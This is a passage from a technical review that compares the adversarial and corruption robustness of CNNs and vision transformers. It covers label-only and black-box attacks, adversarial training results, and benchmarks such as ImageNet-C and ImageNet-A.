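| DeiT-B | 21% | 46% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Swin-T | 22% | 53% | 47% | 70% | 70% |
| Swin-S | 16% | 34% | 51% | 34% | 51% |
| Swin-B | 18% | 31% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

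Under Sign-OPT, DeiT-S looks far more robust than ResNet-50, with a gap of 56 points. SurFree, which is not adapted to transformers, reduces the gap to ten points. Under AdvViT+, ResNet-50 looks more robust than DeiT-S. Zhou and colleagues cite such reversals as evidence that ViTs are not always more robust.

But AdvViT+ is a poor attack for measuring CNNs, because it did worse on ResNet-50 than Sign-OPT+ did. In a fairer comparison, using the best attack for each model, ResNet-50 (70%), DeiT-S (72%) and Swin-T (70%), which have similar numbers of parameters, are practically equal. With 100 images, each figure has a standard error of about five points. The larger transformers were still somewhat harder to fool, at 50% to 60%, but the study has no modern CNN of similar size.

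The difference between the models is slightly clearer in the distances than in the success rates. The best attack on ResNet-50 needed a median L2 change of 2.5, while the best attack on DeiT-S needed 3.4. VGG-16 was by far the easiest target, with a median of 0.4. The adapted attack therefore removed most of DeiT-S's apparent advantage in robustness, though perhaps not all of it.

It is less clear whether AdvViT works because it follows the patches. On DeiT-T, blocks of 16×16 pixels gave a smaller average distance (3.2) than blocks of 8×8 or 20×20 (both about 3.7), as one would expect if alignment helps. But Swin starts with 4×4 patches, and AdvViT+ still raised the success rate on Swin-T from 53% to 70%. The restriction to low frequencies may be the more general reason. That would fit the earlier evidence that ViTs are more sensitive than CNNs to low-frequency changes, and would explain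 why the same restriction weakened the attack on ResNet-50.

The paper's own test of these components exaggerates the effect of the restriction. Removing it lowers the success rate on DeiT-S from 63% to 13%, but the scores without it are identical to those of a version built on the older Sign-OPT, so the underlying search seems to have changed too. When the search is held constant, the full AdvViT design still produces large gains on DeiT-S, adding 36 points to Sign-OPT and 27 points to Sign-OPT+.

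PAR, an earlier label-only attack, starts from a heavily disturbed image and removes the noise patch by patch, first from large patches and then from small ones. Although it was designed for transformers, it succeeded on no more than 33% of images for any of them in the same tests, compared with 53% for ResNet-50 and 74% for VGG-16.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

More recent tests again give different rankings for different attacks. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos) compared several label-only attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs with up to 30,000 queries each. Its own attack, DACES, is an evolutionary search. In each round it draws 23 candidate perturbations from a probability distribution, ranks them by distance from the original and by whether they cause misclassification, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. To save queries,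 it checks only the candidate closest to the original until that candidate crosses the decision boundary, then checks more.

They measured the area under the curve of distance against queries, so an attack scores well if it finds small perturbations early. Dividing their figures by 30,000 gives roughly the typical L2 distance over the whole run:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
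| DACES | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 4.1 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.4 | 5.4 | 12.7 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 7.1 | 5.4 | 12.7 |
| CGBA | 12.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Four of the five attacks make ViT look about twice as hard to fool as ResNet-50, but the fifth, CGBA, makes it look almost four times as easy to fool. With the best attack for each model, the two are nearly equal, at 3.4 for ViT and 3.6 for ResNet-50. CGBA searches for the boundary along a semicircle between the original image and a misclassified one, which works well only if the boundary has a suitable shape. It doesn't treat patches or attention specially. Duwe and colleagues argue that such geometric assumptions make attacks inconsistent across architectures.

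The result did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where the best attack on ResNet-50 scored 5,535 in the original units and the best on ViT scored 52,114, more than nine times as much. Input size may matter, because if the ViT received images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels, the same change to every value would have an L2 length seven times as large.

Another comparison allowed only about 500 queries. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) combine queries with a surrogate. They collect the target's labels for about 300 images, train a small ResNet-18 on them, and attack that network with MIM. If the result doesn't fool the target, they add it to the training data, shrink the search region, and try again. They prove that the method must succeed within a fixed number of rounds, assuming that the surrogate learns the target's labels and that the attack on the surrogate always works,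 even in the shrunken region.

In the paper's score-based tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on 98% of images and ViT-B on 26%. That is one of the largest gaps in favour of a ViT in any of these studies, but the setting was unusual. The perturbations measured 0.25, or 64 grey levels, which is plainly visible and twice the limit of 0.125 given in the paper's description of the method. With so few queries, the result may also reflect ViT-B's tolerance of coarse noise as much as its resistance to an optimised attack. Contract And Conquer fooled both models every time, with an average L-infinity change of 0.122 for ResNet-50 and 0.144 for ViT-B, a difference of only 18%.

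On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded slightly more often against ViT-B (85%) than against ResNet-50 (82%), reversing the earlier order. However, the attacker had an advantage on ViT-B, with 500 queries per image instead of 300. The perturbations on ViT-B also had an average L2 length of 92, which is impossible in a 32×32 image at the perturbation budget used, so the model must have received enlarged images. Zheng and colleagues found that L-infinity query attacks succeed more often on larger images.

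In the label-only tests on ImageNet, nearly every attack reached a 100% success rate, but the perturbations were huge. Success rates need a distance limit to be informative, so the table gives average L2 distances.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 48.8 | 70.1 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.0 | 74.7 |
| GeoDA | 49.7 | 65.5 |
| Contract And Conquer | 35.1 | 49.3 |
| PAR | Not tested | 38.8 |
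| AdvViT | Not tested | 34.5, with 75% success |

The four attacks that Chistyakova and Pautov ran on both models needed 32% to 56% more distance on ViT-B than on ResNet-50. PAR cut the distance on ViT-B to 38.8, which is not reliably different from the best result on ResNet-50, given the spread between images. AdvViT reached a lower average, but it failed on a quarter of the images, probably the hardest. Chistyakova and Pautov did not run PAR or AdvViT on ResNet-50 in this study. PAR had worked better on CNNs than on transformers in the 2024 tests, so it might have lowered the distance on ResNet-50 too.

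## Adversarially trained transformers and CNNs under attack

Without a defence, CNNs and transformers alike lose nearly all their accuracy to a white-box attack of four grey levels. Adversarial training makes such attacks part of the training itself. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

E is the average over training images x with labels y, and L is the loss. The inner maximisation selects the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so each training step runs PGD briefly on a batch and then updates the weights on the altered images. With k PGD steps, an update takes k + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one, so ImageNet studies usually use only one to three steps. The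 results below are for ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

### Smooth activation functions

Adversarial training uses gradients both to build the perturbations and to update the weights, so poor gradients do damage twice. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, blamed ReLU, the usual activation function in older CNNs. ReLU returns x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A smooth alternative is the parametric softplus function:

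f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx)), with slope 1 / (1 + e^(−αx))

For inputs of −0.05 and +0.05, ReLU has slopes of 0 and 1, while softplus with α = 10 has slopes of 0.38 and 0.62. If a small change to the image moves a ReLU unit's input across zero, the unit's whole contribution to the gradient switches on or off, and the gradient computed before the change poorly predicts what happens after it.

To isolate the effect of the gradients, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU for ResNet-50's predictions and used the slope of softplus only when computing gradients during training. They trained the model against one-step PGD attacks and tested it against 200-step attacks.

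| Use of the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Building the perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using softplus for the predictions as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. SILU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, performed best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy.

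Smooth functions usually respond to negative inputs, which ReLU ignores, and this could have caused the gain in robustness. Xie and colleagues therefore built a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, which is smooth only when its parameter equals 1. Raising the parameter from 1 to 2 cut robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%, while a variant that is smooth at every parameter value lost at most half a point. This is good evidence that smoothness itself matters for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

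Replacing ReLU helps less reliably on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 at 8/255, Xie and colleagues gained 2.3 points from softplus, but SILU and ELU did worse than ReLU. However, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that SILU gained 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.13 with extra unlabelled images. The ranking of the other functions differed between those two settings, and ReLU remained a good choice.

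### Defended EfficientNets

Xie and colleagues then trained larger networks with SILU. All but the last model in the table used the ResNet training recipe.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 65.1% | 37.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| EfficientNet-L1 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
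| EfficientNet-L1, longer training and more regularisation | 82.2% | 58.6% |

EfficientNet-B0 was slightly ahead of ResNet-50 after ordinary training but worse on both measures after adversarial training. Such a small network seems to lack the capacity that adversarial training needs, though using a recipe made for ResNets may also have hurt its results.

Among adversarially trained EfficientNets, robust accuracy rose by 19 points from B0 to B7. Larger undefended EfficientNets were less robust to L-infinity PGD, possibly because they take larger images. With adversarial training, larger images appear to help. When Xie and colleagues increased ResNet-50's input from 224 to 380 pixels, its robust accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy less in larger models, by 1.9 points for EfficientNet-L1 compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50.

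The 58.6% for EfficientNet-L1 was measured with PGD, so it isn't directly comparable with AutoAttack scores, which can be several points lower. For a smooth ResNet-50 trained by Bai and colleagues, replacing 100-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 40.3% to 35.5%.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with the same activation

As part of a matched comparison, Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 against one-step PGD. They tried ResNet-50 with both ReLU, its usual activation, and GELU, the smooth function that transformers normally use. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

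| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

Bai and colleagues found a nine-point robustness gap between adversarially trained DeiT and ResNet-50, which disappeared when they gave ResNet-50 DeiT's activation function. They credit DeiT's training recipe for its advantage, but an activation function is arguably part of the architecture, and nothing else from the recipe helped. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the AdamW optimiser, and with DeiT's strong augmentation it became very unstable and sometimes collapsed.

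DeiT-S was just as sensitive. Combining its own augmentation with adversarial images made the training examples too hard, and the network reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. The usual CNN recipe also stabilised DeiT-S, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points and accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.4 points. The two networks therefore tied at 35.5% when each was trained with the recipe that suited it.

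ReLU might also have done better here if training had used a stronger attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists another team's ResNet-50, trained with three PGD steps, at 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is much closer to the GELU network than to Bai and colleagues' ReLU one.

### Convolutional stems

Singh and colleagues examined the stem, the first part of a network, which turns pixels into features. In an ordinary ViT, the stem is a linear step applied to each 16×16 patch. They replaced it with four small convolutional layers, each followed by normalisation and GELU. Each layer halves the width and height, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14, so the transformer still receives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. ConvNeXt starts from 4×4 patches, so its new stem needs only two layers, with 3×3 filters.

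The models below were trained for 300 epochs against L-infinity attacks only. The last two columns show results under attacks not used in training, with an L2 limit of 2 and an L1 limit of 75.

| Model | Stem | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patches | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
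| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

Under the L-infinity attack, the new stem helped ViT-S by about four points and ConvNeXt-T by one. It helped both by roughly ten points or more against the unfamiliar attacks. The benefit was smaller in larger models. ConvNeXt-B gained almost nothing under L-infinity, and ViT-B gained 2.6 points under L-infinity but lost 1.9 under L1. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps against unfamiliar attacks.

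Shao and colleagues found that adding convolution to an undefended ViT lowered its robustness to tiny perturbations. In the adversarially trained models here, adding convolution raised robustness, so a design that is less robust when undefended can still be the better one to train adversarially.

Training made a larger difference than the stem. ViT-S with a convolutional stem reached 34.4% after 50 epochs from random weights and 48.1% with Singh and colleagues' full recipe. ConvNeXt-T rose from 37.6% to 49.5%. The recipe starts from a classifier already trained normally on ImageNet, then adds heavy augmentation and 250 more epochs. Starting from a trained classifier also largely solved the instability that Bai and colleagues had encountered. A ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed to train from random weights but trained well from pre-trained ones.

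Like Xie and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found that larger images improve robustness. Their ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.1% to 57.3% when they increased the image size from 224 to 256 pixels without further training.

### Training, scale and architecture among the leading models

Liu and colleagues compared 55 models and concluded that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on CNNs. They attributed this to Swin's combination of self-attention and a hierarchical layout. Their ConvNeXts are the best check on this explanation because they share the layout but have no attention. Djilani and colleagues report that Swin-L scores 59.56% on RobustBench, the public ranking, and ConvNeXt-L scores 58.48%. The smaller Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are closer still, at 56.16% and 55.82%. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which gives each score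 a standard error of about 0.7 points, so attention can't add much robustness in these pairs.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, started from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models of February 2025. Four were the Swins and ConvNeXts of Liu and colleagues, and three more built on the same weights: two versions of a method called MeanSparse, and MixedNUTS, which combines a robust model with an ordinary one. Six others came from Singh and colleagues, so two teams' recipes account for more than half of the list. The next table shows AutoAttack scores on a common sample of 1,000 images. The same Swin-L scores almost three points higher on this sample than on RobustBench's.

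| Model | Parameters, in millions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 197 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Swin-L, MIMIR (2024) | 197 | 79.0% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 198 | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, Liu and colleagues | 198 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 89 | 77.1% | 58.5% |
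| ViT-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 87 | 76.8% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-101, Liu and colleagues | 45 | 71.0% | 42.2% |

The top of RobustBench's ImageNet ranking seems to have changed little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 30 models in the ranking in July 2026, and its year-by-year comparison ends with 2024. RobustBench aims to list the best known robust accuracy for each model, so an outside attack can also lower an entry's rank after publication.

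The scores from Reznik and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each factor matters:

| Factor | Models compared | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Three Swin-Bs from different teams | 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7% |
| Scale | Four ConvNeXts from Singh and colleagues, 29 to 198 million parameters | 50.1%, 53.6%, 58.5% and 60.5% |
| Attention or convolution | Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L from Liu and colleagues | 62.3% and 60.1% |
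| Attention or convolution | ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B from Singh and colleagues | 56.0% and 58.5% |

Changing the training recipe changed one architecture's accuracy under attack by 19 points. A sevenfold increase in parameters came with a gain of about ten points, although Singh and colleagues trained some sizes for longer than others. In two pairs of models with roughly equal size and recipe, the transformer led by two points in one and the CNN by two and a half in the other. Both gaps are close to the sampling error for 1,000 images.

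Older CNNs tend to be less robust. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own set of defended models, VGG-13 was the weakest, with 49.1% clean and 23.1% robust accuracy. ViT-S/16 led ResNet-50 by 4.3 points, and Swin-B was best. ResNet-101 also trails far behind in the table above, but Liu and colleagues trained it with a shorter schedule and a different optimiser from their other three models there, so it is unclear how much of the deficit is due to the ResNet design.

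Even the leading models lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs in exchange for robustness. Bunzel compared each of the 30 with an undefended model of the same or the closest architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points. The true loss is probably larger, because the undefended figures for several architectures come from an older training recipe, and newer recipes give higher accuracy.

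### Newer work on adversarial training for transformers

*S2O* (2026) describes a training method that accounts for second-order statistics of the weights. The method raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.2 points for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-S on Imagenette. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, then adversarially trained for 40 epochs. Imagenette has only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the gains may not carry over to the full dataset.

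There is also a first theory of what adversarial training does to attention. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a two-layer transformer on artificial images in which one patch carries the class signal, of length ‖μ‖, and the rest are noise. The attacker may change every patch by up to τ. If τ is small compared with ‖μ‖, attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. At moderate τ, the perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise, attention stays spread almost evenly, and the transformer turns into what is in effect a linear model. It can still be robust if the signal is strong enough. In both cases the share of attacked test images that the model gets wrong is at most

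exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

where C is a constant, d the dimension of a patch and SNR the ratio of signal to noise. As τ approaches ‖μ‖, the last factor goes to zero and the guarantee disappears. The team's experiments on small image datasets agree with the theory, but a full-sized Swin or DeiT trained at 4/255 may behave quite differently.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Bai and colleagues found that ResNet-50 and DeiT-S tied, but the tie holds only for the kind of attack used in training. When Singh and colleagues ran other attacks on the same pair, the transformer's accuracy was 41.4% under L2 and 21.8% under L1, compared with 18.2% and 3.9% for the ResNet. The transformer's lead was smaller among newer designs. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of training, ViT-B reached 56.3% under L2 and ConvNeXt-B reached 49.1%, although ConvNeXt-B was slightly ahead under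 L-infinity.

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 architectures against L-infinity PGD at 8/255 with the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs. PVTv2 is a transformer that shrinks its grid of patches in stages.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity, AutoAttack at 8/255 | L2, PGD at 1.5 | L1, PGD at 40 |
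|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| VGG | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| Swin | 80.4% | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% |
| ViT | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% |
| PVTv2 | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% |

The ResNet was best against the attack it had trained on and worst against the others, but whether a model uses attention or convolution does not fully explain this pattern. VGG, an old CNN, behaved almost exactly like the transformer Swin, and CvT, a transformer with some convolution, had the lowest L1 score of all 20 (9.3%).

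The team's explanation is that the better transformers have sparser weights. For a linear classifier, the part of the error bound due to the attack grows with d^(1 − 1/p), where d is the number of input values and p is the norm that limits the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so this factor is about 55 with an L2 limit and 1 with an L1 limit, which favours weights close to zero. PVTv2 and CoAtNet, the two best models across all attacks, had unusually many weights close to zero, but this is only a correlation, because the proof covers linear classifiers and not deep networks.

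Adversarial training also protects much less against attacks with a larger L-infinity budget. The accuracy under attack of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B fell from 56.1% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255. Another 25 epochs of training at the larger budget raised it only to 33.2%.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers separate categories where people do. They used an image generator, with no pixel budget, to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". The four models tested were a ViT-B and the ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L from the table of leading models. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each choice agreed with only one of the two models, so the models' rates of agreement with people had to average 50%. A model with human-like categories could still have scored far above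 the others, but all four scored between 48.6% and 51.3%. By contrast, the majority choice of other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

Seventeen other defended models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training constrains a model only on images within a few grey levels of real photographs, and these pictures lie well outside that range.

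### Black-box attacks on defended models

Djilani and colleagues ran 14 black-box attacks on nine defended models. At 4/255, the best of these attacks succeeded on most images against an undefended ResNet-50. LGV, a transfer attack that collects many versions of its surrogate's weights, succeeded on 90.1% of images. TREMBA, which uses surrogates to learn where to search and then queries the target, reached 89.6%. BASES, which combines several surrogates and adjusts their influence after each output from the target, reached 81.1%. The defended models stopped nearly all of these attacks. The table shows success rates at 4/255, with AutoAttack for comparison.

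| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (mainly white-box) | 43.84% | 25.95% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack (confidence scores) | 16.05% | 8.56% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip (labels only) | 4.29% | 1.42% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | 3.56% | 1.47% | 1.25% |
| BASES (surrogates and queries) | 2.83% | 1.16% | 1.26% |
| LGV (transfer) | 2.92% | 1.07% | 1.03% |

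On Swin-L, Square Attack succeeded on 8.65% of images, and none of the other 13 attacks exceeded 2%. Results on ConvNeXt-L were almost the same. Attention makes little difference to how well an adversarially trained model resists black-box attacks. Going from the base to the large versions of Swin and ConvNeXt slightly lowered AutoAttack's success rate but had no consistent effect on the black-box attacks.

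The defended models are less robust at a budget of 16/255, where TREMBA, Square Attack and SignFlip each succeeded on more than 20% of images against models with standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues also say that the defence reduced Square Attack's success from 79.04% to 16.06%, but this drop seems to reflect both a change of model and a smaller budget. Their account of the experiment gives the 79% for a budget of 16/255 and twice the queries, while the 16.06% matches the results at 4/255.

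MixedNUTS ranked second under AutoAttack at the time of these tests, but several transfer attacks and BASES fooled it more often than they fooled much simpler defended models. MixedNUTS includes an undefended model, and perturbations from ordinary surrogates work well on it. An AutoAttack score can be a poor guide to black-box security when a defence has an undefended part.

### Robust models as surrogates

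The surrogates in those tests were undefended, which puts an attacker at a disadvantage when the target is defended. Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with defended surrogates, keeping the perturbation limit at 4/255. GHOST is a transfer attack that randomly varies its surrogate's connections.

| Attack | Target | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
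| BASES | Undefended ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES | Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| GHOST | Undefended ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST | Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |

BASES became ten times as successful against Swin-L, though it still reached less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. One of its new surrogates was the Swin-B of Liu and colleagues, which has almost the same design and training as the target, so a real attacker without such a close match might do worse. GHOST's success rate also rose, to 8.16%, even though its surrogate was a defended WideResNet, which is a CNN. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of defended models resemble one another even across very different architectures. For transfer to these targets, whether the surrogate is defended seems to matter more than whether it is a CNN or a transformer.

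Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested this more broadly at 16/255. They adversarially trained 36 CNNs and transformers with one low-compute method and chose DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny as small surrogates. They attacked with MIG, which averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the average accuracy of eight larger targets, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

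| Surrogates | Defended targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Undefended | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Both studies found that defended surrogates worked much better than undefended ones against defended targets. Against undefended targets, defended surrogates worked slightly better in Awad and colleagues' tests but far worse in Djilani and colleagues'. The attack budget may explain this difference, because fooling a defended surrogate usually takes larger changes, which a budget of 16 grey levels allows and a budget of four does not. The two teams also used different attacks and training methods, and neither reports results for the same surrogates at both budgets.

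## Accuracy under corruption and other distribution shifts

Fog, camera shake and unusual poses also make classifiers fail, even without an attacker. In early tests on such distribution shifts, transformers were much more accurate than ResNets, and several teams attributed this to self-attention. CNNs that use other parts of the transformer design have since matched transformers on most of these tests.

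### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. There are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as JPEG compression. Each comes in five severities, and models should not train on any of them. The score for one corruption c is

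CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 scores as a percentage, so AlexNet's mCE is 100. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates adjusts for how difficult each corruption is, since fog often hides an object while a change in brightness rarely does. Any other model could serve as the reference.

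If AlexNet's error rates in fog were 60%, 65%, 75%, 80% and 90%, and another model's were 35%, 40%, 45%, 55% and 70%, the sums would be 370 and 245, and the model's score for fog would be 245/370, or 66%. These error rates are invented, but 66 is ResNet-50's actual score for fog. ResNet-50's 15 scores run from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. They average 76.9, and the published mCE is 76.7, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

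A model can get a low mCE by being accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. If the clean errors in the example are 24% and 44%, the relative score is (245 − 5 × 24) / (370 − 5 × 44) = 125/150, or 83%. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's relative score was 105.0, so it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The comparison slightly disadvantages ResNet-50, because AlexNet has less accuracy to lose. Some later CNNs did better on both scores, such as ResNeXt-50, with an mCE of 68.2 and a relative score of 88.6.

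### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected them for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by downloading images for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They discarded an image if either of two ResNet-50s labelled any of its ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, these three steps reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, then 1,452, and finally 80.

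The full set has 7,500 images. The team estimated human accuracy at about 90%, roughly what ordinary classifiers reach on normal photographs of the same classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, got about 2%. Many errors come from backgrounds and textures. One network misclassified a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames.

The name "natural adversarial examples" can mislead, since nobody optimised the images against the model being tested. However, the way the images were selected puts ResNet-50 at a special disadvantage.

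### Stylized-ImageNet and texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) introduced Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with each picture repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The object's outline mostly survives, but its texture no longer helps to identify it. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 16.4% on these pictures, compared with 92.9% on ordinary ones.

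To check that the repainting removes local clues, they used versions of ResNet-50 that see only small squares of the image at a time. With 9×9-pixel squares, such a network reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it.

A separate test used 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Of the decisions that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape (the shape bias) was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

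Training can reverse this preference without changing the architecture. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. Further training on ordinary ImageNet made that network choose texture 79.7% of the time, according to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020). Hermann and Chen (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that architecture had only a small effect. Milder cropping during training, together with colour distortion, noise and blur, made their models choose shape most of the time.

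Training on stylized images can also make a network more robust to corruption. When Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 trained on both stylized and ordinary images, its mCE was 69.3 instead of 76.7. But Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained only on stylized images became more sensitive to blur, so a preference for shape does not help with every corruption.

### Why these scores do not measure resistance to attack

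A corruption test measures an average, while an attack looks for the worst case:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε )

The 2013 experiments showed that random noise rarely produces the few changes that fool a model, but an attacker can use the gradient to find them. Robustness to attack doesn't guarantee robustness to corruption, because heavy fog changes many pixels by far more than the four grey levels usual in adversarial training.

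Changing how a model is trained can make it more robust to distribution shifts but less robust to adversarial attacks. Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 once with light augmentation and once with DeiT's recipe. DeiT's recipe raised the ImageNet-C score, which is 100 minus the corruption error, from 30.0 to 41.5, but lowered robustness to a combination of attacks at their smallest budgets from 22.3% to 18.7%. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k also improved results on all the natural shifts they tested and reduced robustness to the combined attacks, for both CNNs and ViTs.

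Adversarial training made the CNNs worse on ImageNet-C but slightly improved the ViTs and MLP-Mixers. Training ViT-B/16 on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images raised its ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 42.3 with light augmentation and from 41.5 to 48.5 with DeiT's recipe.

A defence that fails against adversarial attacks can still help with other distribution shifts. Stronger attacks had already defeated adversarial logit pairing, a training method meant to resist them. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests on small images, a network trained with this method changed its label 41% less often over a sequence of slightly altered pictures.

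### The dispute over self-attention

Paul and Chen made an early case for transformers in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, which compared ViT with the BiT family of ResNets. One popular explanation was that self-attention lets distant parts of an image exchange information. Bai and colleagues then made attention the main explanation for DeiT's accuracy on shifted images. Two replies followed, from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, and from Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. (This Wang is not the first author of the 2026 review of transfer attacks.) Tang and colleagues had meanwhile found CNNs ahead of ViTs. The four teams compared different models and trained them differently:

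| Study | Main comparison | Training data | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Several recipes for ResNet-50, 100 or 300 epochs |
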